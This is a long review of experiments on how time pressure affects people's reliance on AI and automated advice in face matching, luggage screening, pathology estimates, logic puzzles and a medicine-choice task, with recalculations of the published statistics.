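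A rough estimate of the missed opportunities also depends on how often people's first answers were right when the system was wrong. On those trials, accuracy fell between the first and final answers by 44% of its starting value at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. Together with the 138 switches, these drops imply that first answers were right only about 44% of the time on the six pairs where the system was wrong. The pairs that were borderline for the network were evidently hard for people too. The table gives the resulting disagreements per 100 trials.

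| | Switched to the system's answer | Kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| System right, person wrong | 15.0 | about 15.4 |
| System wrong, person right | 1.4 | about 2.0 |

Refusing right advice lowered accuracy by about 15 points, eleven times as much as accepting wrong advice. Much of this difference arose because the system was wrong on only 6 of 78 pairs, so participants had few chances to be misled. They didn't distinguish well between right and wrong advice. They switched to the system's answer in about 49% of disagreements when it was right and about 40% when it was wrong. At these rates, and with unaided accuracy of 65%, the two errors would lower accuracy equally only if the system were right about 59% of the time, making it less accurate than the participants themselves. This assumes that participants' mistakes were independent of the system's.

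Hua and colleagues had also predicted that people would accept more wrong advice at 2 seconds. The fall in accuracy was larger at 2 and 5 seconds than at 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Participants' confidence largely determined whether they switched. When the system was right, they corrected at least 64% of their wrong guesses but at most 32% of the wrong answers they had called definite. Giving up guesses more readily makes sense because definite answers were more accurate (73.9% right, compared with 57.1% for guesses), but even definite answers were far less accurate than the system (92.3%). Participants gave 3,442 definite first answers, of which about 898 were wrong, while the system was wrong on 225 of the 3,442 trials. Even if participants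 had been right on all 225, the system would have been right in 898 of 1,123 disagreements, or 80%. The same calculation gives at least 82% for probable answers and 84% for guesses, so keeping answers they felt sure of would not have beaten always copying the system.

Knowing the system's accuracy did not prevent this. A person can accept that a system is right 92% of the time and still believe that it is wrong about a particular pair of faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) found that people with more trust in automation gained more from a simulated face-matching system. The average participant was still less accurate than the system, whatever their level of trust, but a relatively skilled subgroup using the system was more accurate than either the subgroup or the system alone.

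People also reject good advice without time pressure. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on how concern about one's image affects the use of AI. Participants knew that the recommendations were 85% accurate. Those in the treatment group followed them 4.5 percentage points less often than the control group and scored 2.7 points lower. These figures imply that each refusal reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 60 points, from 85% to about 25%.

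Time pressure could make underreliance worse if people need time to give up an answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support for emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which participants decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time to decide. The paper attributes this to anchoring on the first answer. Hua and colleagues did not limit the time for revising, so their results may overstate how much advice helps when the deadline also covers the revision.

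In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Those with 12 seconds to decide used the advice less accurately than those with 25 seconds and felt their workload was higher. The accuracy measure combines failures to accept good advice with failures to reject bad advice, so it doesn't show which became more common.

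### Drone targets and medical images

Some older experiments found instead that time pressure corrected underreliance. They come from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and used simple automated aids that predate current AI. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated detector. Participants depended on the detector more under time pressure, which improved their overall performance when the detector was highly reliable and worsened it when the detector was unreliable.

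In a related experiment from the same year, Rice and Keller compared people's performance with that of the aid itself. According to Tunstall and Rice's summary in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and equalled or exceeded the aid's performance.

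This effect is stronger than the one in the face-matching study, where hurried participants still did slightly worse than unhurried ones. Hurried people do better only if their deference to the aid rises enough to make up for their poorer judgment. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and a person is right 80% of the time without time pressure and 60% with it. If the unhurried person switches to the aid's answer in half of disagreements, they are right 87.5% of the time. The hurried person has to switch in 79% of disagreements to match that.

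People may also keep complying with an accurate aid once the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions of a similar task with an aid that was 95% reliable. Those who were under time pressure in the first session did equally well in the second whether or not they were still under pressure. They had learned that complying improved their results, and they kept doing it even when they had time to overrule the aid. This suggests that unhurried people underuse a good aid partly because they haven't learned how much more accurate it is than they are.

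Rice and colleagues suggested, based on their results, that time pressure could be used to get people to rely on highly reliable aids. Deliberately hurrying people would be risky, since the same study found that time pressure lowered performance when the aid was unreliable. Tunstall and Rice found that even with a reliable aid, time pressure helped less when targets were easy to find. This is probably because an aid adds less when people can find the target themselves, which is also how Hua and colleagues explain their earlier null result.

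Later experiments with a highly reliable aid found a smaller benefit. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with the aid. The time limit changed from trial to trial in one experiment and stayed the same within each block in the other. The researchers measured sensitivity, or how well people could tell images with a target from images without one, separately from any general tendency to answer "target" or "no target".

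In both experiments, time pressure reduced people's sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. People with the aid were still less sensitive than the aid alone, however much time they had. In Rice and Keller's experiment, by contrast, time pressure had brought people up to the aid's level.

Stricter time limits may explain part of the difference. Rieger, Manzey and Heilmann suggested this when their luggage-screening experiment also failed to find the benefit that Rice and colleagues had reported. The earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid.

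### Luggage screening with a less accurate aid

In that experiment, advice made people slightly less accurate. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second before it turned grey, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each bag they had inspected.

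In half of the trials, participants also had an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. Before each bag appeared, the aid showed a green circle for no threat or a red one for a weapon, and a frame of the same colour stayed around the image during the search.

Participants averaged 88.3% correct alone and 86.3% with the aid. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, averaged over trials with and without the aid, and the researchers found no evidence that the aid reduced this drop. People given 5 seconds searched faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second instead of 11.3%, but they missed more weapons. Some of these misses may be late answers, because the experiment counted a missing response as "no weapon".

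The aid was less accurate overall than people working alone, so the average loss is roughly what the break-even rule would predict. The kind of mistake the aid made also mattered. In each block of 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Rieger and colleagues chose this balance because real screening systems also accept false alarms to avoid misses. The published averages imply that the aid lowered people's accuracy on harmless bags from about 87% to 83% and left their accuracy on bags with weapons at about 90%, below the aid's own 97%. Participants therefore adopted some of the aid's false alarms without getting better at finding weapons.

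Hurried participants had more to gain from the aid than the overall accuracy suggests. The aid alone had a sensitivity, or ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, of 2.59. People averaged 2.81 with 10 seconds and 1.96 with 5 seconds, so the aid was worse than unhurried people but clearly better than hurried people. Yet the hurried group did not rely on it measurably more than the unhurried group.

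### Why advice restores more in some cases

The most obvious difference is how accurate the aid was compared with the people using it. The face-matching system was 27 percentage points more accurate than participants working alone, and its advice raised their accuracy at every viewing time. The luggage aid was 3 points less accurate than participants, and its advice lowered their accuracy. An aid that was right 85% of the time, as the luggage aid was, would have helped a lot in the face-matching task, where people were right about 63% of the time after a 2-second look.

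People's knowledge of an aid also matters, and its overall accuracy may not be the most useful thing for them to know. Participants in the luggage study knew only that the aid could miss weapons or raise false alarms, and that they should decide for themselves whether to follow it. They did not know that most of its mistakes were red frames. In a block of 60 bags, 22 of the 23 green frames were right (96%), but only 29 of the 37 red frames were (78%). A hurried person who knew this could have accepted every green frame and judged the other bags alone. At the hurried group's average accuracy of 83.7%, that rule would give about 88% correct, assuming that bags with red frames were no harder than the others. Someone who knew only the aid's overall accuracy of 85% would have had no reason to adopt this rule, and might reasonably have ignored the aid.

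Advice also changes how much people search. People searched the medical images less when they had the aid, and less still under time pressure, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that people followed the aid's advice without checking it thoroughly. This explains how an aid can cancel the effect of time pressure, because a shorter search does little harm if people take the answer from the aid anyway. In the luggage study, people with the aid also stopped searching harmless bags sooner, but the aid was not accurate enough to make up for the shorter search. The timing of the advice may matter, since in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), an aid reduced the effect of time pressure on luggage screening only when its advice came after people had inspected the bag.

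Reduced search also hinders complementarity, which depends partly on people correcting the system's mistakes, as *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* points out. Someone who has barely looked at the image has little evidence for spotting those mistakes. Hua and colleagues point to research that avoids the problem by having people and algorithms judge the same faces independently and then combining the two judgments statistically, which can be substantially more accurate than either alone. People then never have to decide whether to give up their own answer, but they do need enough time to form one.

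## Wrong advice under a deadline

Time pressure could make wrong advice more harmful in two ways. People might accept it more often, or they might accept it equally often but end up further from the right answer. The effects on frequency and severity can differ within the same experiment.

Suppose a laboratory test needs a tissue sample with at least 25% tumour cells. A pathologist estimates 22% for a sample that actually has 20%, but an AI estimates 60%. If she moves 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate, her final estimate is about 40%, and if she moves 54% of the way, it is about 43%. She wrongly passes the sample as usable in both cases, so the frequency of accepted errors is the same, but her estimate is further off in the second. A yes-or-no answer has no such distance to measure, so only the frequency can change.

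### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The experiment by Rosbach and colleagues measured both. Its 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images twice, first alone and then with an AI. The AI gave its own estimate, showed an example of each kind of cell, and could mark every cell it detected with a coloured dot.

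The researchers used real answers from a working detection system. They had trained it on breast cancer images from one collection and tested it on images from three collections. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest, overestimating on some and underestimating on others.

In each round, experts judged half of the images against a 10-second countdown, which matched the average time of the fastest person in a pilot test. After 7.5 seconds, the image and the AI's advice blurred. Experts could still answer after the countdown ended, so it was milder than a strict deadline. The researchers note that pathologists at work are usually short of time because they have many samples to get through, not because they face a countdown for each sample.

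The average distance from the true percentage, in percentage points, was as follows.

| | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI clearly reduced errors overall. Time pressure seems to have reduced accuracy less when experts had the AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The rise from 13.6 to 15.3 was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045), and a direct test of whether the AI changed the effect of time pressure was not significant (p = 0.46).

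Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the truth, using the threshold for direct DNA sequencing from the example above. They counted a judgment as overturned if the expert was correct alone, the AI was wrong, and the expert was then wrong with the AI. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, with 19 among the 280 made under time pressure and 19 among the 280 made without it.

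In another 29 cases, right advice corrected a wrong judgment. More judgments therefore went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though advice brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Both results are possible because a small change can push an estimate across the threshold. An expert who moves from 27% to 24% when the truth is 30% has changed by only three points but now counts as wrong. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI, which can't be ruled out because nobody repeated the task alone.

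The overturned judgments were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. The researchers concluded from this that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. They reported the difference without a significance test because so few cases were left. A rough estimate from the published standard deviations, assuming the 38 cases were independent, gives the 8.4-point difference a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 21, so it could easily be due to chance.

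Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to greater reliance on the advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that average reliance within the overturned cases was 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it. That increase seems too small to explain the result. If the AI's estimate was 40 points from the expert's own, moving another 7% of the way would add less than 3 points to the error. Most of the 8.4 points would have to come from something else, such as worse advice on the images involved, worse first estimates or chance.

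### How much weight the experts gave the advice

Across all the images, average reliance rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The measure is a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = distance moved / (distance moved + distance still left to the advice)

This measure equals the weight of advice whenever the final estimate falls between the first estimate and the AI's. Unlike the weight of advice, it always stays between 0 and 1. It is undefined only when all three estimates are the same, whereas the weight of advice is undefined whenever the first estimate equals the AI's. But it ignores direction, so moving away from the advice also counts as reliance. An expert who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and drops to 30% scores 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25.

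Inconsistency can therefore look like reliance. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, ignores the AI's advice of 60%, and then gives a second estimate that is 5 points higher or lower at random. Her average score is about 0.21. If the difference is 10 points, her average score is about 0.38. Experts in a hurry are probably less consistent, so their score could rise even if they paid no more attention to the AI.

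The researchers also used a mixed-effects model, which predicts each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

final estimate = b₀ + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI's estimate + adjustment for the expert

The weights b₁ and b₂ measure how strongly each estimate influenced the final one. The adjustment accounts for some experts' tendency to give higher numbers than others. Without it, the model would treat 20 estimates by one expert as if they came from 20 different people.

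| Estimates included | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 10-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Under time pressure, the AI's estimate counted for more and the expert's own for less, although the expert's own still counted slightly more than the AI's. Unlike the reliance score, this model takes direction into account, but inconsistency in the experts' estimates can distort it too. Each expert started both rounds with the same set of images and the same time condition, so the first estimates of the hurried images were also hurried. A less consistent first estimate predicts the final one less well, and the model then gives more weight to the AI's estimate because the AI's estimate and the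 final one are both related to the truth. Experts probably relied on the AI more under time pressure, but the true increase may be smaller than the increase in either measure.

The last two rows suggest that experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave good advice more than twice the weight of bad advice, but they didn't ignore bad advice. Part of this difference would appear even if experts couldn't tell the two apart. When an expert's first estimate is unusually far off, a second attempt will tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate AI's estimate. The researchers didn't report these two rows separately for hurried and unhurried estimates, so it's unclear whether time pressure made experts worse at recognising bad advice or increased the weight they gave to all advice.

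A further model related reliance to experience and confidence. The reliance score was 0.06 lower for each step up through four experience bands, from under 5 years to over 15. This implies a gap of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups, but only two participants had less than 5 years' experience. The score was also 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the first estimate, on a five-point scale, though this result was borderline significant. It was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the final estimate.

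The researchers suggest that experts who feel reassured by an AI rely on it more. But experts may also feel surer because they have just moved towards the AI's number and now agree with it. The researchers acknowledge that lower reliance among experienced experts isn't necessarily good, because these experts may also reject accurate advice. The model didn't include time pressure, so it doesn't show whether experience protects people when they are in a hurry.

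### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

Counting overturned judgments misses the cases where the expert was already wrong and the AI agreed. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, call this false confirmation. They cite a study of doctors assessing the risk of repeated ear infections, in which almost no doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it. These cases made up two-thirds of the study's errors.

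Their paper appears to analyse the same 28 experts and 20 images, so it doesn't independently confirm the other results. They expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. Earlier research had found that criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time.

The researchers looked at cases where the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. This figure was 0.65 without time pressure and 0.56 with it. The researchers interpret the difference as less confirmation bias under time pressure.

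A simpler explanation is that experts move a fixed percentage of the way towards the advice, whether the gap is large or small. Moving 35% of the way leaves 65% of the original gap, which gives a slope of 0.65 without any confirmation bias. Moving 44% of the way gives a slope of 0.56. The lower slope under time pressure could therefore be another sign that experts gave the advice more weight, as the other analyses had already suggested.

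Rosbach and colleagues knew that a fixed weight could produce such a slope, so they ran a second test. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of their own and 0.43 when it was further away. This looks more like confirmation bias, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. For close advice only, the researchers excluded cases unless the AI's estimate and the expert's final estimate were wrong in the same direction as the expert's first estimate, which selects cases where experts stayed near the AI. They also didn't split this test by time pressure, so its effect on confirmation bias remains unknown.

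### Logic puzzles with a 30-second limit

The pathologists' AI was a real system, so the researchers couldn't choose how often it was wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled this in three experiments. They gave a chatbot based on GPT-4o hidden instructions to answer about half the puzzles correctly and the rest incorrectly.

The seven puzzles came from a reworded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. When the chatbot was wrong, it gave the tempting answer with a short explanation. Participants could ask it for help or ignore it, and they typed their own final answers.

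Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Their Study 1 had 359 participants and no time limit. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was programmed to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was programmed to give wrong ones. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

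Study 2 tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, with a countdown, and the rest had no limit. Everyone could use the chatbot for six of the seven puzzles and did the other one alone. An unanswered puzzle counted as wrong. The table includes separate figures for frequent users, who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
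|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Frequent users correct when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users correct when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

### Does time pressure increase cognitive surrender?

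In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, people with a 30-second limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often than people with no limit, and followed its wrong answers about as often. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on the chatbot. One news report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, also names time pressure as a factor that can affect people's willingness to outsource their thinking.

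The largest change was in how often people followed right advice, which was about 13 percentage points lower with a 30-second limit than with no limit. People with no limit followed right advice a little more often than wrong advice, while people with 30 seconds did the reverse. Time pressure may have made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

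Reading and using advice takes time, which may explain some of the drop. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research showing that people take less advice from an AI when the advice is harder to process. In Shaw and Nave's Study 2, participants had 30 seconds to open the chat, ask a question, read the reply and type an answer. Some may have run out of time. If Shaw and Nave counted those cases as not following the advice, both follow rates under time pressure are too low.

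The follow rate for wrong advice could also be too high. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people were already inclined to give, so someone who ignored the chatbot and answered on instinct would appear to have followed it. This would happen more often under a deadline, because people in a hurry are more likely to answer on instinct.

Pooling all three studies, Shaw and Nave did find evidence that time pressure increased surrender. They classified what people did after consulting the chatbot in cases where it was wrong. The percentages for people without a time limit or incentives are approximate because they are calculated from the published changes.

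| After wrong advice | No limit or incentives | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | about 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and answered incorrectly | about 6% | 14% |

Shaw and Nave report that time pressure roughly tripled the odds of surrender (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88). The percentages in the table give almost the same ratio if one compares people who followed the advice only with those who rejected it and answered correctly. If one also includes those who rejected the advice but got the puzzle wrong, people rejected wrong advice about 24% of the time without pressure and 20% with it, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.3.

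People under time pressure rejected wrong advice nearly as often as people who weren't, but they were much less likely to then find the right answer. About three-quarters of those who rejected the advice without time pressure found it, compared with less than a third of those with 30 seconds. The people with 30 seconds may have suspected that the chatbot was wrong but had no time to work out the answer themselves.

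Frequent users also showed no sign of losing more accuracy to wrong advice under a time limit. Compared with the puzzle that everyone did alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 26.5 points without a time limit and 20.5 points with one, while right advice raised it by 33 points without a limit and 39 points with one. The switching model predicts roughly this pattern if people follow advice equally readily in both conditions, because hurried people start with fewer correct answers to lose. The comparison is rough because the unaided figures include everyone, whereas frequent users chose to consult the chatbot. They also trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less than other participants.

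### Incentives and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to reduce surrender. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others received no bonus or feedback, and neither group had a time limit.

With incentives and feedback, people rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% without them, though they still followed it more than half the time. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they weren't simply becoming suspicious of the chatbot.

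| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when it was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when it was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Much of the improvement probably came from people solving more puzzles themselves, since their accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy, by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and about 19 points with them. These losses were almost the same share of unaided accuracy (28% and 29%). People given incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice more often, but they would also have solved more puzzles correctly without the chatbot.

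The experiment doesn't show whether money or feedback made the difference, because participants received both or neither. Feedback could have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong, which money alone wouldn't do. It's also unclear whether either would help someone with only 30 seconds, who may want to check the advice but be unable to.

### Too few wrong answers

A study that finds no effect of time pressure on how often people accept wrong advice is weak evidence if the AI was rarely wrong. Each participant then sees only a few errors, and would have made some of the same mistakes without the AI. The face-matching study by Hua and colleagues, which also found no reliable effect, has this weakness.

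The pathology experiment had 19 overturned judgments in each condition. If the 560 estimates are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points lower under time pressure to 4 points higher. The true rate under time pressure could therefore be 11% instead of 7%, which would be a serious increase for a laboratory. An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the rate doubled, to about 14%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 10%, it would need about 1,350 estimates in each condition, nearly five times as many. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

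The 7% figure is a share of all estimates, so it also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of cases, and experts alone were right in 70% of those, they would have made 98 correct judgments that wrong advice could overturn. It would have overturned 38 of them, or 39%. If hurried experts started with fewer correct judgments, 19 overturned judgments would also be a larger share of that smaller number.

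Shaw and Nave made the AI wrong half the time, which gives much more evidence about wrong advice. In roughly 750 cases in Study 2, someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. A simple calculation from the follow rates suggests that time pressure changed how often people followed wrong advice by between a 9-point fall and a 4-point rise. The true range is somewhat wider because each person contributed several cases, but a large increase looks unlikely in this task.

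The disadvantage is that few people would keep using an adviser once they noticed it was wrong half the time. Participants in Study 2 received no feedback, so they may have treated the chatbot as they would any other. With feedback, such a high error rate could make people more careful. An experiment on a highly reliable AI therefore needs many participants who each see only a few errors.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

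People with good judgment can still accept wrong advice, because they don't know in advance which advice is wrong. Following a usually correct adviser can be the best policy even though it sometimes leads to errors. If the hurried person in the earlier example always followed the AI, they would accept all its mistakes, but their accuracy would rise from 60% to 90%.

Shaw and Nave accept this point and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Shaw told Dolan (2026) that the important thing is calibration, or knowing when the AI is helping you think and when it is thinking for you (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*).

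The paper's own results show that advice can help even when it is often wrong. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people in Study 2 were still more accurate on average with it than without it, by 5 points with no time limit (51.9% compared with 46.9%) and by 6 points with 30 seconds (38.9% compared with 32.6%). The puzzles were so misleading that people working without the chatbot were less accurate than it was. In Study 3, incentives and feedback raised unaided accuracy to 64.2%, and the chatbot no longer helped. People averaged 63.3% with it. This is what the break-even rule predicts for an adviser that is right about half the time.

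The extra weight that hurried pathologists gave to the AI may also have been reasonable. When two estimates are unbiased and make independent errors, the most accurate combination gives the AI this weight:

best weight on the AI = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (AI's error)²)

The pathologists' average error without AI advice rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points under time pressure. If the AI's average error was also 13.6, the best weight on its advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. With an AI error of 10 or 20 points, the best weight would still rise by about 0.05. The observed rise in reliance, from 0.48 to 0.54, is almost exactly that size. Greater reliance under time pressure is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias. This doesn't prove that the experts weighed the advice well, because the calculation assumes independent and unbiased errors, and the real ones probably were not.

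This defence depends on people being unable to tell which advice is wrong, so it is weaker when checking is easy. Anyone who adds up the prices in the bat-and-ball puzzle can see that a 10-cent ball gives a total of $1.20, not $1.10. People have little excuse for accepting that answer when they have plenty of time, but they have more when they get 30 seconds and spend some of that reading the chatbot's explanation.

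It also assumes that all errors matter equally. According to Rosbach and colleagues, overestimating the share of tumour cells in an unsuitable sample is generally worse than underestimating it in a suitable one, because testing the unsuitable sample may give a false negative and lead to the wrong treatment. A pathologist might therefore be right to resist advice that would move a sample above the threshold, even from an AI that is more accurate on average.

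Finally, a person can follow advice for good reasons and still be too sure of the result. In Study 1, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Someone who accepts wrong advice in a hurry and feels sure of it has little reason to recheck the case when there is more time.

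## Advice before or after the person's own judgment

People in a hurry have to skip some of the work of reaching an answer, and whether an AI's advice comes before or after their own answer affects what they skip, although with plenty of time they can do the same work in either order.

Suppose that solving a problem from scratch takes 40 seconds, reading an AI's recommendation takes 5, and checking it takes 10. A person who sees the recommendation first can read and check it in 15 seconds. If they solve the problem themselves first, they need 45 seconds to reach their own answer and read the AI's, or 55 if the two disagree and they check the recommendation. Two minutes is enough time to solve the problem and check the advice in either order, but someone with 30 seconds only has time to check the advice.

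The shortcut is risky because an answer can fit without being the best one. In the head-start model, time pressure makes wrong early advice more harmful.

### Medicines for sick aliens

In 2024, Swaroop and colleagues used the alien-medicine puzzles to compare advice given before and after the person's own judgment, with and without time pressure. To choose a medicine, participants sometimes had to infer a symptom from one rule and then use it in another. For example, one alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Brain fog meant low blood pressure, and low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. The rules also allowed vitamins, but tranquilizers were the better choice because they accounted for more of the symptoms.

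The best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and any other 0. The AI recommended the best medicine on about 60% of puzzles, the second-best on 20% and a wrong one on 20%, so its average score was 0.70. Its first two recommendations were always the best medicine, because early mistakes can make people distrust an AI. Each recommendation came with a short explanation that named an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure.

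Participants who checked too little could accept a second-best recommendation. If the AI recommended vitamins, a participant could confirm that the rules allowed them and stop before discovering that tranquilizers were better. On hard puzzles, participants had to check many other medicines to be sure that the recommended one was best.

One group got advice before making their own judgment, and another got it afterward. In a mixed group, each puzzle was randomly assigned advice first, advice second or no advice. A smaller group never got advice. A clock showed a suggested time of 60 seconds for each puzzle, and people who judged first had a suggested 20 seconds more to revise their answer.

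### What time pressure changed

The second experiment gives the cleaner comparison. Each of its 316 participants worked for one 20-minute session, either with the clocks throughout or without them.

| | No advice | Advice-first | Judgment-first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no clocks | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Score, clocks | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | 86 | 76 | 79 | 76 |
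| Seconds per puzzle, clocks | 44 | 41 | 55 | 54 |
| Overreliance, no clocks | – | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Overreliance, clocks | – | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Time pressure lowered people's accuracy by 15 points when they worked alone, but by only 3 when they had advice, whether it came before or after their own judgment. Advice therefore prevented about four-fifths of the loss, although this estimate is rough because the unaided group was small.

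Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before making their own judgment were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than people who judged first, but their overreliance was 15 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant, while the difference in score was not. Without time pressure, the two orders didn't differ reliably in speed, overreliance or score. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that giving advice first offers the better trade-off between accuracy and time under time pressure, and that neither order is better without it.

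Some of the time difference comes from the extra step. Hurried people without advice took 44 seconds, so the 55 seconds for judgment-first is consistent with solving the puzzle alone and then spending about 11 seconds on the advice. People who judged first also had a longer time limit, 80 seconds in total instead of 60.

The higher overreliance lowered the score surprisingly little. The AI's advice was wrong or second-best on about 40% of puzzles, so a 15-percentage-point difference in overreliance means following such advice on 6 more puzzles in every 100. If all six involved a second-best medicine, this would lower the average score by at most 0.03. People who saw the advice first may also have accepted more of the good recommendations, which would offset part of the loss. An AI whose bad advice was always completely wrong could do more harm at the same rate of overreliance.

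It is less certain that the order matters more under time pressure than without it. Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice came first and by 8 when people judged first. Based on the published standard errors, the 10-point difference between these increases has a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to 27. Time pressure also saved 11 more seconds per puzzle when the advice came first than when people judged first, with an interval of about −6 to 28. Both differences are in the expected direction, but either could be due to chance.

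The mixed group, whose members got advice in both orders, is a further reason for caution. They were faster with advice-first both without the clocks (60 seconds compared with 95) and with them (43 seconds compared with 66), so the order affected their speed at least as much when they weren't under time pressure. The scarcity effect, which appeared only without the clocks, may explain this.

### Score per minute

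Dividing the average score by the average time gives a single measure of accuracy and speed. Under time pressure, the results are:

- advice-first: 0.74 / 41 × 60 = 1.08 points per minute
- judgment-first: 0.76 / 55 × 60 = 0.83 points per minute
- no advice: 0.51 / 44 × 60 = 0.70 points per minute

Without the clocks, the figures are 0.61, 0.60 and 0.46. The two orders are almost equally productive when people have time, but giving advice first is about 30% more productive when they don't. In a 20-minute session, a hurried person would treat about 29 aliens and earn 21.7 points if the advice came first, compared with 22 aliens and 16.6 points if they judged first.

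This measure is reasonable when there is a long queue and each mistake does limited harm, but it is the wrong one when there is only one case to decide. A doctor with a single patient may have no better use for the 14 seconds and would prefer the more accurate arrangement, if there is one.

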